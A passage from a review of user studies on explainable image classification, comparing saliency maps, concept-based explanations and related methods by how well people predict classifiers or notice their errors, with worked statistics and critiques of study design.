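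No method was best on every dataset. The raw gradient came last among the real methods on huskies but was among the best on leaves. Colin and colleagues suspect that the size of the features explains this. The raw gradient breaks up a large area such as snow into scattered dots, which readers may take for noise, but it can trace a leaf's veins. Grad-CAM's coarse grid covers the snow well but blurs the veins. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, helped on both huskies and leaves. If feature size is the reason, a user would need to know roughly what kind of feature the classifier relies on before choosing a method, even though the map is supposed to reveal that.

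### Why the maps failed on the foxes

Colin and colleagues tested three explanations for the failures. The first was that the maps were unfaithful to the fox classifier, but the fox maps did not stand out as unfaithful on the usual deletion test. Across tasks and methods, faithfulness was only weakly related to usefulness, and if anything negatively. On the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had some of the best faithfulness scores.

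The fox maps were no more complicated than the others, so complexity probably doesn't explain the fox results. The researchers measured complexity by compressing each map as a JPEG file, since complicated pictures compress less well than simple ones. By this measure, simpler maps were more useful on one of the tasks.

The researchers favour the explanation that a heatmap shows which region the classifier uses but not which features of that region matter. On the husky task, the region is enough, because anyone who sees the background highlighted will notice that it is snow in one photograph and grass in another. On the fox task, a map may highlight the ears of both species, and the reader can't tell whether the classifier responds to their width, colour or how pointed they are. As evidence, the researchers used software that estimates how alike two image regions look to people. The more alike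 the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, the less the maps helped, and the fox regions looked very alike under every method.

The account is plausible, but the correlation behind it comes from only three tasks. The fox task also differs from the husky task in other ways. Nobody had given the fox classifier a simple rule to follow, and its mistakes may have no pattern that a person could learn from 15 examples, whatever the explanation shows. A better test would give people the missing information about "what" and see whether they improve. CRAFT later took a step in this direction by running the same utility test on concepts.

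### Does faithfulness matter at all?

The six methods differ in faithfulness, but also in how coarse, noisy and cluttered their maps look. Any of these visual differences could hide an effect of faithfulness, so the results don't show that people do equally well with accurate and inaccurate maps. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by varying only the accuracy of the heatmap.

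The researchers had to use charts instead of photographs to control how correct the heatmaps were. Each chart shown to the 200 participants had a randomly wandering line, to which the researchers had added either a bump (class A) or a dip (class B) at a random place. The random wandering produced similar bumps and dips, so participants needed the heatmap to find the added one. The "AI" was a simulation whose answer always matched the added bump or dip, so the researchers knew the correct explanation for every chart. They could then shift the heatmap sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place.

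Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it. The heatmap stayed visible during the test, which Colin and colleagues wouldn't have allowed. But its position was unrelated to the class, so it couldn't reveal the answer, and participants still had to look at the line underneath it.

| Heatmap on the right place | Correct predictions | Described the rule correctly |
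|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing gives 50%, so the heatmaps were almost useless once 30% of the highlighted area was in the wrong place. The difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance.

The average for fully correct heatmaps combines people who predicted very well with others who stayed near 50%. Nobody got more than 75% of their predictions right with the two least accurate sets of heatmaps.

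Faithfulness therefore matters when it varies enough. Baer and colleagues note that earlier comparisons used methods whose faithfulness scores were often close together, which may be why no effect appeared. A map that scores a few points higher on an automatic test may be no more useful to its reader. The study had no group without heatmaps, though, and line charts leave far less room for interpretation than photographs.

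Some participants predicted the AI's answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. Even with perfect heatmaps, 31 of 51 people named something the AI did not use, such as the general trend of the line.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop and LIME on ImageNet photographs. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of an image. They evaluated the maps by users' opinions, by tasks that test users' understanding and by automatic metrics. According to Baer and colleagues, the best method differed across these three kinds of evaluation.

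### When a classifier has more than one sufficient reason

A single heatmap can also mislead because it suggests that the classifier needs the highlighted region. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) divided each image into a grid of 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that preserve at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. Vasu and colleagues later did a similar search with named parts.

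Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that a photograph shows a woodpecker. The threshold is then 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%. Some of the results might be:

| Visible part of the photograph | Confidence | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 91% | yes |
| Head without the red crown | 45% | no |
| Back and tree trunk | 88% | yes |
| Back without the trunk | 60% | no |

A heatmap of this photograph might highlight only the head. Someone who relies on the heatmap would expect the classifier to fail when a leaf hides the head, but the classifier can still answer confidently from the back and trunk.

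In about 80% of ImageNet's validation images, the search found a sufficient region of 10 patches or fewer, roughly a fifth of the picture. Using Grad-CAM to choose the patches achieved this for only about half of the images. By Li's count, about 30% of images have more than one sufficient region if two regions may share a patch. (Shitole and colleagues also give averages of about two regions per image without overlap and five with it, which are hard to reconcile with their own percentages. In the same search without overlap, 79% of images had just one.)

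The researchers displayed the results in a structured attention graph. The top shows up to three sufficient regions that overlap as little as possible. Below each region, the graph shows copies with one patch removed and the classifier's confidence in each copy, continuing downwards until confidence falls below 40%. A reader can see that several regions are sufficient and which patches matter most within each.

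The user study divided 60 engineering students into three groups. One saw Grad-CAM maps, one saw maps from I-GOS (the research group's own heatmap method), and one saw attention graphs. Each student answered ten questions. For each question, students saw two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden and chose the copy they thought the classifier would more confidently assign to the original class. They answered first without an explanation and then again with one.

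Participants were right 57% of the time on average without an explanation and 86% of the time with attention graphs. With I-GOS and Grad-CAM heatmaps, they scored 54% and 53%, which was not significantly different from their score without an explanation. Li suggests that a single heatmap may have drawn attention to one region when other regions would have done as well.

Students who used the graphs were also less confident when they were wrong than when they were right, while those who used heatmaps were about equally confident either way.

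Answering the same question twice could improve scores by itself, which is why Colin and colleagues kept their groups separate. The students with heatmaps also answered twice and didn't improve, so a second attempt can't explain the benefit of the graphs. Leakage is a more serious worry, because the graph stayed on the screen and listed the classifier's confidence for many partly hidden copies of the same photograph. The two copies in the question were not listed, but some of the listed copies could be similar to them. In the woodpecker example, a student who sees the row "back and tree trunk, 88%" needs little understanding of the classifier to judge a copy that shows the back, the trunk and a bit of sky.

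The study therefore shows that people can work out how the classifier will treat other versions of one photograph when they can see its results for similar versions. It doesn't show that they could predict the classifier's answer for a new photograph of a woodpecker. Li also describes the test images as having several sufficient regions, which most images don't have.

The graph's presentation also mattered a great deal. Li reports that with an earlier version of the graph, people spent 140% more time on the questions than they did without an explanation, and were no more accurate. They spent much of the time comparing the patches in the question with the patches in the graph. The researchers then made the graph interactive, so that clicking on one of the two copies highlighted the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. Response times fell by 30%, and accuracy rose from 66% with the old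 version to 86%.

Shitole and colleagues tested the components separately on 40 more students. Removing either the highlighting or the lower levels of the graph reduced scores significantly. The graph without highlighting still led to higher scores than either heatmap, so its information helped somewhat even when the graph was awkward to use.

### Asking people how they feel instead

Two studies from 2026 show why asking people whether an explanation seems good can't replace a prediction experiment, even though asking is easier.

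*Perceived System Predictability* (2026) introduced a questionnaire about how predictable a system feels and applied it to a shape classifier and several versions of a text sentiment classifier. Changing the format of the explanation changed how predictable the system felt but not how well people predicted it. When the system behaved more randomly, people predicted it less well but did not feel that it had become less predictable. Still, people who found the system more predictable tended to predict it better, while people who trusted it more predicted it notably worse.

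Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the heatmaps. The ratings correlated with prediction accuracy only in the group whose heatmaps were fully correct. People with faulty heatmaps could not tell from their own impressions how well they were predicting, and in practice nobody knows in advance whether a heatmap is faulty.

Some recent studies collect both predictions and ratings. *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025), for instance, counts how often participants guess the model's answer and also asks about trust and satisfaction. Others still rely on ratings alone. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, March 2026) reports a study of 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students saw raw-gradient maps from three versions of a classifier: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, which uses images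 altered to cause mistakes, and one that combined adversarial training with a step that smooths the network's internal activations.

For each map, the students rated on a scale from 1 to 5 whether it gave enough information to understand the model's decision (sufficiency) and whether it made them trust the classification. They also chose the most comprehensible of the three maps for the same image. Nobody had to predict an output. The table sets their answers beside the accuracy of the classifiers on ordinary, unaltered images from the two datasets in the study, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles):

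| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy, clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The students gave more trust to the classifiers that make about twice as many mistakes. That trust could be reasonable, because adversarial training greatly improves accuracy on images altered to fool the classifier (from 9.5% to 67.7% on clothing). But the students could not have seen the extra mistakes or this improvement in a heatmap. They praised the smoothed maps for being less noisy and matching the object better, but a map can match the object without matching what the classifier uses. On the husky task, for example, a map that neatly outlined the dog would have misrepresented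 what the classifier used.

Bhusal and colleagues also ran automatic tests, in which the smoothed maps were more stable than those from adversarial training alone and about as faithful. They reasonably present the ratings as evidence of how people perceive the maps, but rating a map as sufficient doesn't show that a student understood the model's decisions. To test that, the researchers could have shown each student one classifier's maps and then asked the student to predict its answers on new images, including some it gets wrong.

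## Do named concepts help people predict a classifier?

A concept name such as "wide ears" would specify which property of a fox's ears matters to the classifier, which a heatmap over the ears does not show. This is the main reason to expect concept explanations to succeed where saliency maps failed, but there is little evidence so far that they do. In the most direct experiment, people who worked with named, weighted concepts did only slightly better than people who saw example photographs.

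### Ticking concepts in a photograph

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 crowd workers, who rated their own knowledge of machine learning at 2.5 out of 5 on average. The classifier sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene, but each question offered only four, so a random guess was right 25% of the time. For each photograph, participants ticked the concepts on a list that they could see in the photograph. The page showed an explanation for each of the four scenes, with a score that changed as they ticked. They then chose the scene they thought the classifier had predicted.

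To see how the scores work, take three weights from the real "bedroom" explanation (bed +4.2, windowpane +0.8, chair −0.8) and invent some for "living room" (bed −2.0, chair +0.5). The photograph shows a bed, a chair and a window:

| Concepts ticked | Bedroom | Living room |
|---|---|---|
| Bed, chair, windowpane | 4.2 | −1.5 |
| Bed, chair | 3.4 | −1.5 |
| Chair, windowpane | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Missing the window does no harm, but missing the bed changes the answer.

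Three groups used explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts, respectively. A fourth group instead saw ten photographs that the classifier had assigned to each scene. Nobody was in more than one group, and all four groups worked from the same pool of photographs.

| Explanation | People | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
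| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 25 | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

"Concepts recognised" is the share of the concepts in a photograph that people ticked, ignoring ticks for things that weren't there. People recognised a smaller share when the list was longer, but the predictions hardly changed, probably because the added concepts had small weights, like the windowpane in the example.

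The last column measures different things in different rows. For the concept groups, the researchers used a formula to score each scene from the boxes a participant ticked, and counted the highest-scoring scene as that participant's prediction. The 64.8% is therefore the accuracy of the formula applied to people's ticks. Someone who ticked every box correctly would score 100% even if they understood nothing about the classifier. The people with example photographs had to make their own predictions.

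The 100% follows from how the researchers chose the photographs. They used only those for which the explanation, given the correct concept labels, produced the same scene as the classifier. This makes sense for their purpose, which was to find out how many concepts people can handle, but it favours the concept groups. Suppose the explanation matches the classifier on 80% of all photographs. Those would contribute 0.8 × 64.8 ≈ 52 points to overall accuracy. To reach even 60%, people would have to be right on 41% of the remaining photographs, where correct ticks lead to the wrong scene. (The example group might also do worse on those photographs, so this doesn't settle which group would win.)

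Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. When they showed participants how the accuracy of an explanation rises with its length, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. But participants predicted no worse with 32 concepts than with 8, and nobody did the task with more than 32. The recommendation is therefore based on how much effort the task took, how well participants recognized the concepts and how many they preferred, rather than on prediction accuracy.

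### How certain is a difference of 4.8 points?

With 8 concepts, accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than with example photographs. The standard deviations were large, at 23.9 points for the concept group and 30.2 for the example group. Ramaswamy and colleagues give the group sizes in a supplement, so we can estimate the uncertainty:

standard error = √(23.9²/25 + 30.2²/25) ≈ 7.7 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to +20 points (4.8 ± 15.5). This assumes that the standard deviations describe differences between participants, which seems right because individual right-or-wrong answers would have a standard deviation of nearly 50 points. The groups saw the same photographs, so comparing them set by set might narrow the interval somewhat.

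Combining the three concept groups doesn't reduce the uncertainty much, because most of it comes from having only 25 people in the example group. The concept groups' average lead over the example group is 3.8 points, with an interval from about −9 to +17. The researchers would have needed about 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.8 points.

The paper's phrase "little to no advantage" fairly describes the averages, but the study could easily have missed a useful benefit or a moderate harm. Even the drop in recognition from 71.7% to 56.8% has an interval of roughly 2 to 28 points by the same method, so it is fairly clear that recognition fell, but not by how much. It is also hard to tell whether people did worse because the list was longer or because the added concepts, such as "sconce", were harder to spot.

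### Names that depend on someone else's photographs

The concepts in this experiment were labels that people had given to the photographs in a probe dataset, not features of the classifier. The researchers fitted a separate formula that predicts the classifier's output from those labels. A different probe dataset can produce a different explanation of the same classifier.

The concepts in an explanation can depend on the dataset used to produce it. For the class "hockey arena", the top concepts from the ADE20K dataset were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. Those from the Pascal dataset were plaything and road, which would be little help in predicting the classifier's answer for a new photograph. The Pascal explanation for "corn field" included "dog". Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's photographs but only 0.5% of ADE20K's, and Pascal's pictures labelled "bedroom" tend to show a person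 or an animal asleep on a bed.

Methods that look inside the network have the same problem. Network dissection named one neuron "horse" with the Pascal dataset and "pool-table" with ADE20K. The neuron's overlap score with horses was 0.171 in Pascal but only 0.011 in ADE20K, a difference that came from the pictures because the neuron was the same. Few such neurons respond strongly to both of the concepts they are named after. Of the 69 neurons with very different names tested in the supplement (the main text counts 60), only 7 did.

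Concept activation vectors did no better. The researchers trained vectors for 32 common concepts on each dataset. The vectors detected their concepts reasonably well, but the two vectors for the same concept, one from each dataset, had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 would mean the same direction. Two people who test a classifier for "bed" using different datasets may therefore be testing quite different directions.

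Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked whether a network could plausibly be using the named concepts. If a classifier recognises bathrooms by first recognising bathtubs, bathtubs should be easier to detect than bathrooms. They trained simple detectors for the concepts on a network's late-layer activations and scored them by normalised average precision. This measures how well a detector ranks images with the concept above images without it, adjusted for how rare the concept is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For bird attributes and bird species, the medians were 2.3% and 65.9%.

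"Bathroom" itself scored 43.3%, higher than all five of the top concepts in its explanation: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). Probably the classifier recognises the room in some other way and bathtubs are merely common in bathrooms. Such an explanation may work on typical photographs but fail on one of a bathtub in a showroom.

This test could miss concepts that the network uses, because the concept detectors could use only a simple combination of late-layer activations and some concepts had just over ten example images. The network may also detect a small object in an earlier layer and pass on only what it needs, in which case a detector on the late layer would miss the object. The researchers think a concept must be easy to learn for an explanation based on it to be correct, but they don't treat ease of learning as proof that the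 explanation is correct. Ease of learning may not be necessary either, since the network might use a concept that these detectors fail to learn.

### Right about the top class and wrong about the rest

Extracting concepts from the classifier avoids depending on a fixed list of labels, but it doesn't make the explanation faithful. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), tested seven extraction methods by doing what a reader would have to do, which is to multiply each concept's activation by its importance and add up the results:

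class score = Σ (importance of concept × activation of concept)

They then converted these scores and the classifier's own to probabilities, and measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. For example, if the classifier gives "woodpecker" 90% and "redpoll" 10%, and the explanation gives 60% and 40%, the error is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The error ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible).

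These results are for a ResNet-50 object classifier, with five concepts per class. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues introduced the ICE method together with their matching test. Rank correlation measures how closely the explanation's ranking of all the classes matches the classifier's, with 1 for a perfect match.

| Method | Same top class | Probability error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.366 |
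| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| Random concepts and importances | 1.3% | 0.883 | 0.00 |

The other two methods rarely picked the right top class and had errors about as large as the random explanation's. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful.

A person who only has to predict the top class would still do very well with most of the explanations in the table. The probability error also penalizes CRAFT heavily because its importances are shares of variation, not weights on the scale of the classifier's scores. The sums are therefore probably too small, which gives all classes similar probabilities. Multiplying the importances by a constant might remove much of that error, but it wouldn't change the rank correlation, which is low for every method.

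A poor ranking matters when a photograph is close to the border between two classes, like the snowy woodpecker that the invented classifier labeled a redpoll. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the large errors occur partly because most methods find the concepts for a class using only images of that class. The concepts for "redpoll", for example, would be found without any images of woodpeckers.

Another explanation combined real concept directions, copied from the classifier's last layer, with random importances. It still predicted the right top class 97.5% of the time, although its probability error was 0.862. Predicting the top class correctly is therefore weak evidence that an explanation's importances are meaningful.

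### Peekies and Stretchies

People's answers about a real classifier are hard to mark because nobody knows for certain what it uses. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using computer-generated animals. Each animal has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. In a "Peeky", one pair of legs sits further in towards the middle of the body, and in a "Stretchy" it sits further out. The researchers can separately change the animal's colour, block shape and posture, as well as the background.

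They planted two extra clues. Where the legs were ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Stretchies with clearly extended legs also tended to have rounder blocks, although shape gave no extra help in the ambiguous cases. After training a classifier on these images, the researchers changed one property at a time to see what it had learned:

| Property changed | Predictions that flipped | Change in score explained by the property |
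|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 93% |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 75% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 31% |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0% |
| Background | 2.6% | 1% |

The right answer is that legs, colour and shape matter, while posture and background don't. The evidence for including shape but not posture is in the last column. Bending the animal flipped almost as many predictions as changing its shape, but only the shape changes pushed the score in a consistent direction.

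*Two4Two* (2021) reports an earlier study with 30 people in which 43% noticed a planted colour clue and 47% a planted rotation clue when they saw only examples of the classifier's answers. A good explanation could therefore have helped many more people notice the clues.

In the main study, 240 people with academic degrees judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the classifier. The researchers had fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance, and they kept 192 people after removing those who had copied their answers or badly misunderstood the task. Each participant saw 50 images, presented in one of three ways:

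- The baseline was a grid of images in five columns, from those the classifier was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies.
- Counterfactuals showed how an image would have to change to alter the classifier's answer. The network was reversible, so the researchers could shift its internal features towards "Stretchy" and turn the result back into a picture.
- Concepts were five learned directions, each illustrated by images with the relevant regions highlighted. They had no names.

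| Correct judgements | All | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

The simple grid beat the concepts by a huge margin. It did about as well as the counterfactuals overall, although the counterfactuals helped people find the colour clue. (The text of the paper gives 31.7% for the concepts, a small mismatch with its own table.)

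A score of 32% is lower than people would have got by answering "relevant" every time (60%) or "irrelevant" every time (40%). People who saw concepts tended to believe the opposite of the truth about what the classifier used, and 81% of them thought the background mattered.

Their comments explain part of this. Many expected a relevant property to be highlighted completely and consistently, so when a highlight covered the whole animal, they concluded that the legs weren't relevant. Others saw that a highlighted animal could mean that its colour, shape or rotation mattered, with no way to tell which. The highlights also came from a grid of only 8 by 8 squares, so they probably spilled onto the background, which would explain why so many people thought the background was relevant.

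The concepts were also weak. Sixt and colleagues had to adapt ICE to a network with negative activations, and even the five concepts they selected had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34 with the classifier's score. They therefore didn't mark the concepts as evidence for either animal, whereas the grid showed exactly how certain the classifier was about every image. The result is strong evidence against showing these concepts this way, but not against naming them, because participants saw no names. A name such as "animal colour" might have helped the confused participants, though an accurate name might have been impossible if each direction mixed several properties.

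### Unnamed concepts in the utility test

The best results for concepts come from *CRAFT*, which used the same three tasks, procedure and utility score as Colin and colleagues' study of saliency maps. CRAFT cuts photographs into crops and describes each crop's activations as a sum of a few shared patterns, in amounts that can't be negative. For example, if three neurons have activations (2, 1, 4) on a crop, the sum could be 2 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 1, 0). Each pattern is a concept, illustrated by the crops that contain the most of it. To measure a concept's importance, CRAFT randomly varies the amounts of the concepts and calculates how much of the variation in the class score comes from that one, including its effects in combination with others.

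One group of participants saw these concepts for each class. Another also saw heatmaps of where the concepts appeared in each example photograph. A third used ACE. The table gives average accuracy, with utility scores in brackets:

| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Best saliency map for the task | 82% (1.34) | 85% (1.13) | 60% (1.00) |
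| ACE | 71% (1.15) | 79% (1.05) | 47% (0.78) |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 85% (1.38) | 85% (1.12) | 53% (0.88) |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 94% (1.53) | 86% (1.15) | 52% (0.87) |

On huskies, people with the full explanation got about 20 of the 21 answers right, compared with 13 for people without one. The effect is large, and the heatmaps clearly contributed to it. On leaves, CRAFT was about as useful as the best saliency maps, and its lead of one percentage point is too small to mean much with 32 participants.

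The figures for "none" and for the saliency maps are those of Colin and colleagues, so the concept groups did the experiment later than the people they are compared with. Both studies screened participants in the same way, and a change in the pool of crowd workers is unlikely to explain a gap of 32 points. It could easily explain a gap of one or two. (The group sizes for the husky task, 32, 22 and 22, also don't add up to the stated total of 84.)

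On foxes, people did worse with every kind of concept explanation than with none. If about 30 people in each group had answered by coin flip, the difference between two group averages would typically vary by about 3 points. Real people's scores vary more than that, but the 13-point deficit for ACE still looks like harm. The uninformative saliency maps gave weaker evidence that an explanation can be worse than none.

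CRAFT was designed to show what the classifier responds to in an image, which Colin and colleagues found missing from saliency maps, but it didn't help people predict the fox classifier either. This fits the suspicion that the classifier's mistakes have no learnable pattern. But the crops CRAFT shows may also convey concepts poorly, since a dozen pictures of ears can be as ambiguous as a heatmap over them. Correctly naming the concept could help only if the crops are the problem.

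CRAFT deals with unclear concepts by splitting them into sub-concepts, using an earlier layer of the network. In the intruder test, this raised non-experts' scores by 6 points (p = 0.043), while the experts' improvement of 5 points could be chance. When people chose whether a sub-concept or its parent better suited an image crop, about three quarters of the answers favoured the sub-concept. According to the paper, some concepts are still hard to label, and automatically written captions might help people understand them, but the experiment didn't include any.

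CRAFT's success on huskies is compatible with its poor score in Kumar and Ahuja's test. The two results concern different classifiers, and the husky task only requires people to learn that the background determines the classifier's answer. They can learn this from a picture of snow even if every number attached to it is wrong.

### Recognising the answer in a drawing

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) turns explanations of a facial-expression classifier into line drawings. It first predicts facial movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow, and then draws the lines of the photograph that belong to the important movements. The study measures something other than how well people predict the classifier, although it sounds like a test of prediction.

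In the main experiment, 176 people saw a drawing, a saliency map or a photograph for a fraction of a second, sometimes as little as 33 milliseconds. They then chose which of six expressions it conveyed and which facial movements they had noticed. At 33 milliseconds, people matched the classifier's answer more often with the new drawings than with the original photograph. With longer viewing times, they also recalled more of the relevant facial movements from the new drawings than from other drawings or saliency maps.

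The study measured how quickly a picture conveys an answer that the classifier has already given. Zhang and colleagues point out in a footnote that this differs from predicting what the classifier will do, and no participant had to predict its answer for a new face. A drawing that spelled out "happy" would get a perfect score. The method slightly favors such drawings, because it adjusts the lines to make the drawing resemble the predicted label, as judged by a model that compares images with text.

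The researchers didn't test verbal concepts either, leaving them to future work. They expect drawings to remain more intuitive, partly because the technical names for facial movements, such as "lip corner depressor", are hard for most people to understand. Their concern is reasonable, because a name helps only readers who can recognise what it refers to. Participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study missed many of the listed concepts, even though most of the names were ordinary household words.

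Results for text classifiers are more encouraging. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people inferred a model's output correctly 98% of the time on beer reviews and 87% on news articles, compared with 83% and 78% with an older concept method. However, they could see the explanations while answering, which may have revealed some answers. The researchers had also chosen the two tasks on which people did worst without explanations, which left the most room to improve. Other text studies, such as *ConSim* (2025), use language models in place of participants, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can answer without using the explanation.

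### The same feature with and without its name

To find out what a name adds, researchers would have to show two groups the same feature with the same images, and give only one group a name that a person had written for it. None of these studies did that:

| Study | What differed between conditions | Names in the explanation | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Weighted concepts or example photographs | Yes, from dataset labels | Tick concepts and choose the predicted scene |
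| Sixt and colleagues | Grid, counterfactuals or concepts | No | Judge which properties matter |
| *CRAFT* | No explanation, concepts, or concepts with heatmaps | No | Predict new answers |
| *SketchXplain* | Type of picture | No | Recognise the expression |

Two studies of agreement came close to testing whether named concepts help people predict a classifier. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues held the features and images fixed, but they varied the heatmaps, and people only rated how interpretable the result was. They mention that matching their concepts to text labels may interest some users. Elisha and colleagues had people describe concepts in their own words but didn't ask others to predict the classifier using these descriptions.

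This limits what we can conclude from the gains and the null results. CRAFT's gain on huskies shows that people can predict a classifier better after seeing its extracted concepts. Participants may well have thought "snow" when they saw the crops, and silently naming the concept themselves could account for part of the gain. The result doesn't show that a printed name would have helped further, and it could have added little because accuracy was already 94%.

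The small difference in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study doesn't show that names are useless, either. Their concept groups saw names and weights without example images, while the other group saw example images without names or weights. The names could have helped, with the effort of ticking boxes cancelling the benefit. They could also have misdescribed what the classifier uses, or correctly described concepts that were hard to spot in a new photograph.

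A cleaner experiment could use a classifier like the invented bird classifier. Every participant would see the same photographs, heatmaps and feature weights. One group would see the label "feature 4", and another would see "snow", a name already checked on photographs other than the feature's strongest examples. A third group would see a plausible but wrong name, such as "branch". If both names improved predictions equally, the benefit would probably come from having any word as a label. If only the correct name helped, the benefit would come from its meaning.

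The test photographs would matter as much as the choice of groups. People can predict the classifier's answer for typical woodpeckers without looking at the explanation, so the test should include photographs where snow determines whether the classifier answers "woodpecker" or "redpoll". It should also include features whose example images are ambiguous, because a name adds little when a dozen photographs all plainly show snow. If answers varied as much as they did in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, each group would need about 115 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point benefit.

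## Do explanations help people do the task or notice errors?

Most people who use a bird classifier need to identify the bird correctly and notice when the classifier is wrong. They don't need to predict the classifier's answer, because the app shows it to them. Experiments on whether explanations help people identify birds or notice errors have had mixed results, and a good score on either task is easy to mistake for evidence that people understand the classifier.

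### Agreeing with a classifier without understanding it

Suppose the invented classifier sorts 1,000 photographs into "woodpecker" and "redpoll" and gets 900 right. A birdwatcher who has never seen an explanation also gets 900 right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birdwatcher right | 810 | 90 |
| Birdwatcher wrong | 90 | 10 |

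The person and the classifier give the same answer for 810 + 10 = 820 of the 1,000 photographs, or 82%. If a researcher asked her to predict the classifier's answers, she could score 82% just by naming the birds. But she would predict only 10 of the classifier's 100 mistakes, which would suggest that she was naming the birds instead of predicting the classifier. Real agreement is often higher than 82%, since a blurry photograph is hard for both.

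Conversely, someone who knows nothing about birds but can predict the classifier perfectly would name 90% of the birds correctly by repeating its answers, but would never notice its mistakes.

Li warns against mistaking people's skill at the task for an understanding of the classifier, and sees this mistake in Ghorbani and colleagues' user study of ACE.

### Seagulls and cancer cells

Users can reasonably want explanations to help them get better at the task. Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a bird identification app. Fourteen wanted to learn from explanations how to identify birds themselves, and 7 wanted to use explanations to decide when to trust the app.

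Li's group tried to teach people in this way with the XNN, their small network that condenses a classifier's late layer into a few features. Non-experts had to tell apart five kinds of seagull that look very similar. Seeing the XNN's features as heatmaps raised their accuracy from 56% to 72%, where guessing would give 20%. (Li calls this a 28% improvement, which is the relative gain.)

Explanations did not help people classify four types of breast cancer cell. The group had expected a benefit here too, because the task seemed hard for anyone without training in molecular biology, but after a short learning period during the study, people did almost as well as the network. Li concludes that explanations can improve people's performance only on tasks that are difficult for them, and that such tasks are hard to find.

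The seagull result shows that people can learn something about gulls from a network's features, but it is weak evidence that they understood the network. A heatmap over the right part of the bill, like an arrow drawn by an ornithologist, would help a beginner even if the network had used the wing. Li also warns that user studies can cover only a few classes, so researchers may be tempted to pick the ones where their method works. He would like researchers to follow small studies with large ones, as in drug trials, and to publish the failures too.

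To separate people's own skill from their understanding of the network, Li proposes testing them on several networks of differing accuracy and asking them to predict what each will do. The birdwatcher shows why this could work. If she ignores the classifier and names the bird, and the classifier's accuracy is a, she predicts its answer this often:

0.9 × a + 0.1 × (1 − a)

| Classifier's accuracy | Her predictions, if she only names the bird |
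|---|---|
| 95% | 86% |
| 75% | 70% |
| 55% | 54% |

Someone who understood all three classifiers would not get worse at predicting them like this. The proposal still needs a comparison group without explanations, because a weak classifier's mistakes may be erratic and therefore hard for anyone to predict. Colin and colleagues got a similar effect with single classifiers by choosing test photographs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them.

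### Can people tell right predictions from wrong ones?

The largest set of experiments on noticing errors comes from Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*. (Sunnie Kim, the first author, also led the Merlin interviews.) They ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, 950 people in all, and tested four kinds of explanation:

- Grad-CAM heatmaps.
- BagNet, a classifier that scores small patches of the image separately and adds up the scores, so that its heatmap shows exactly the evidence it used.
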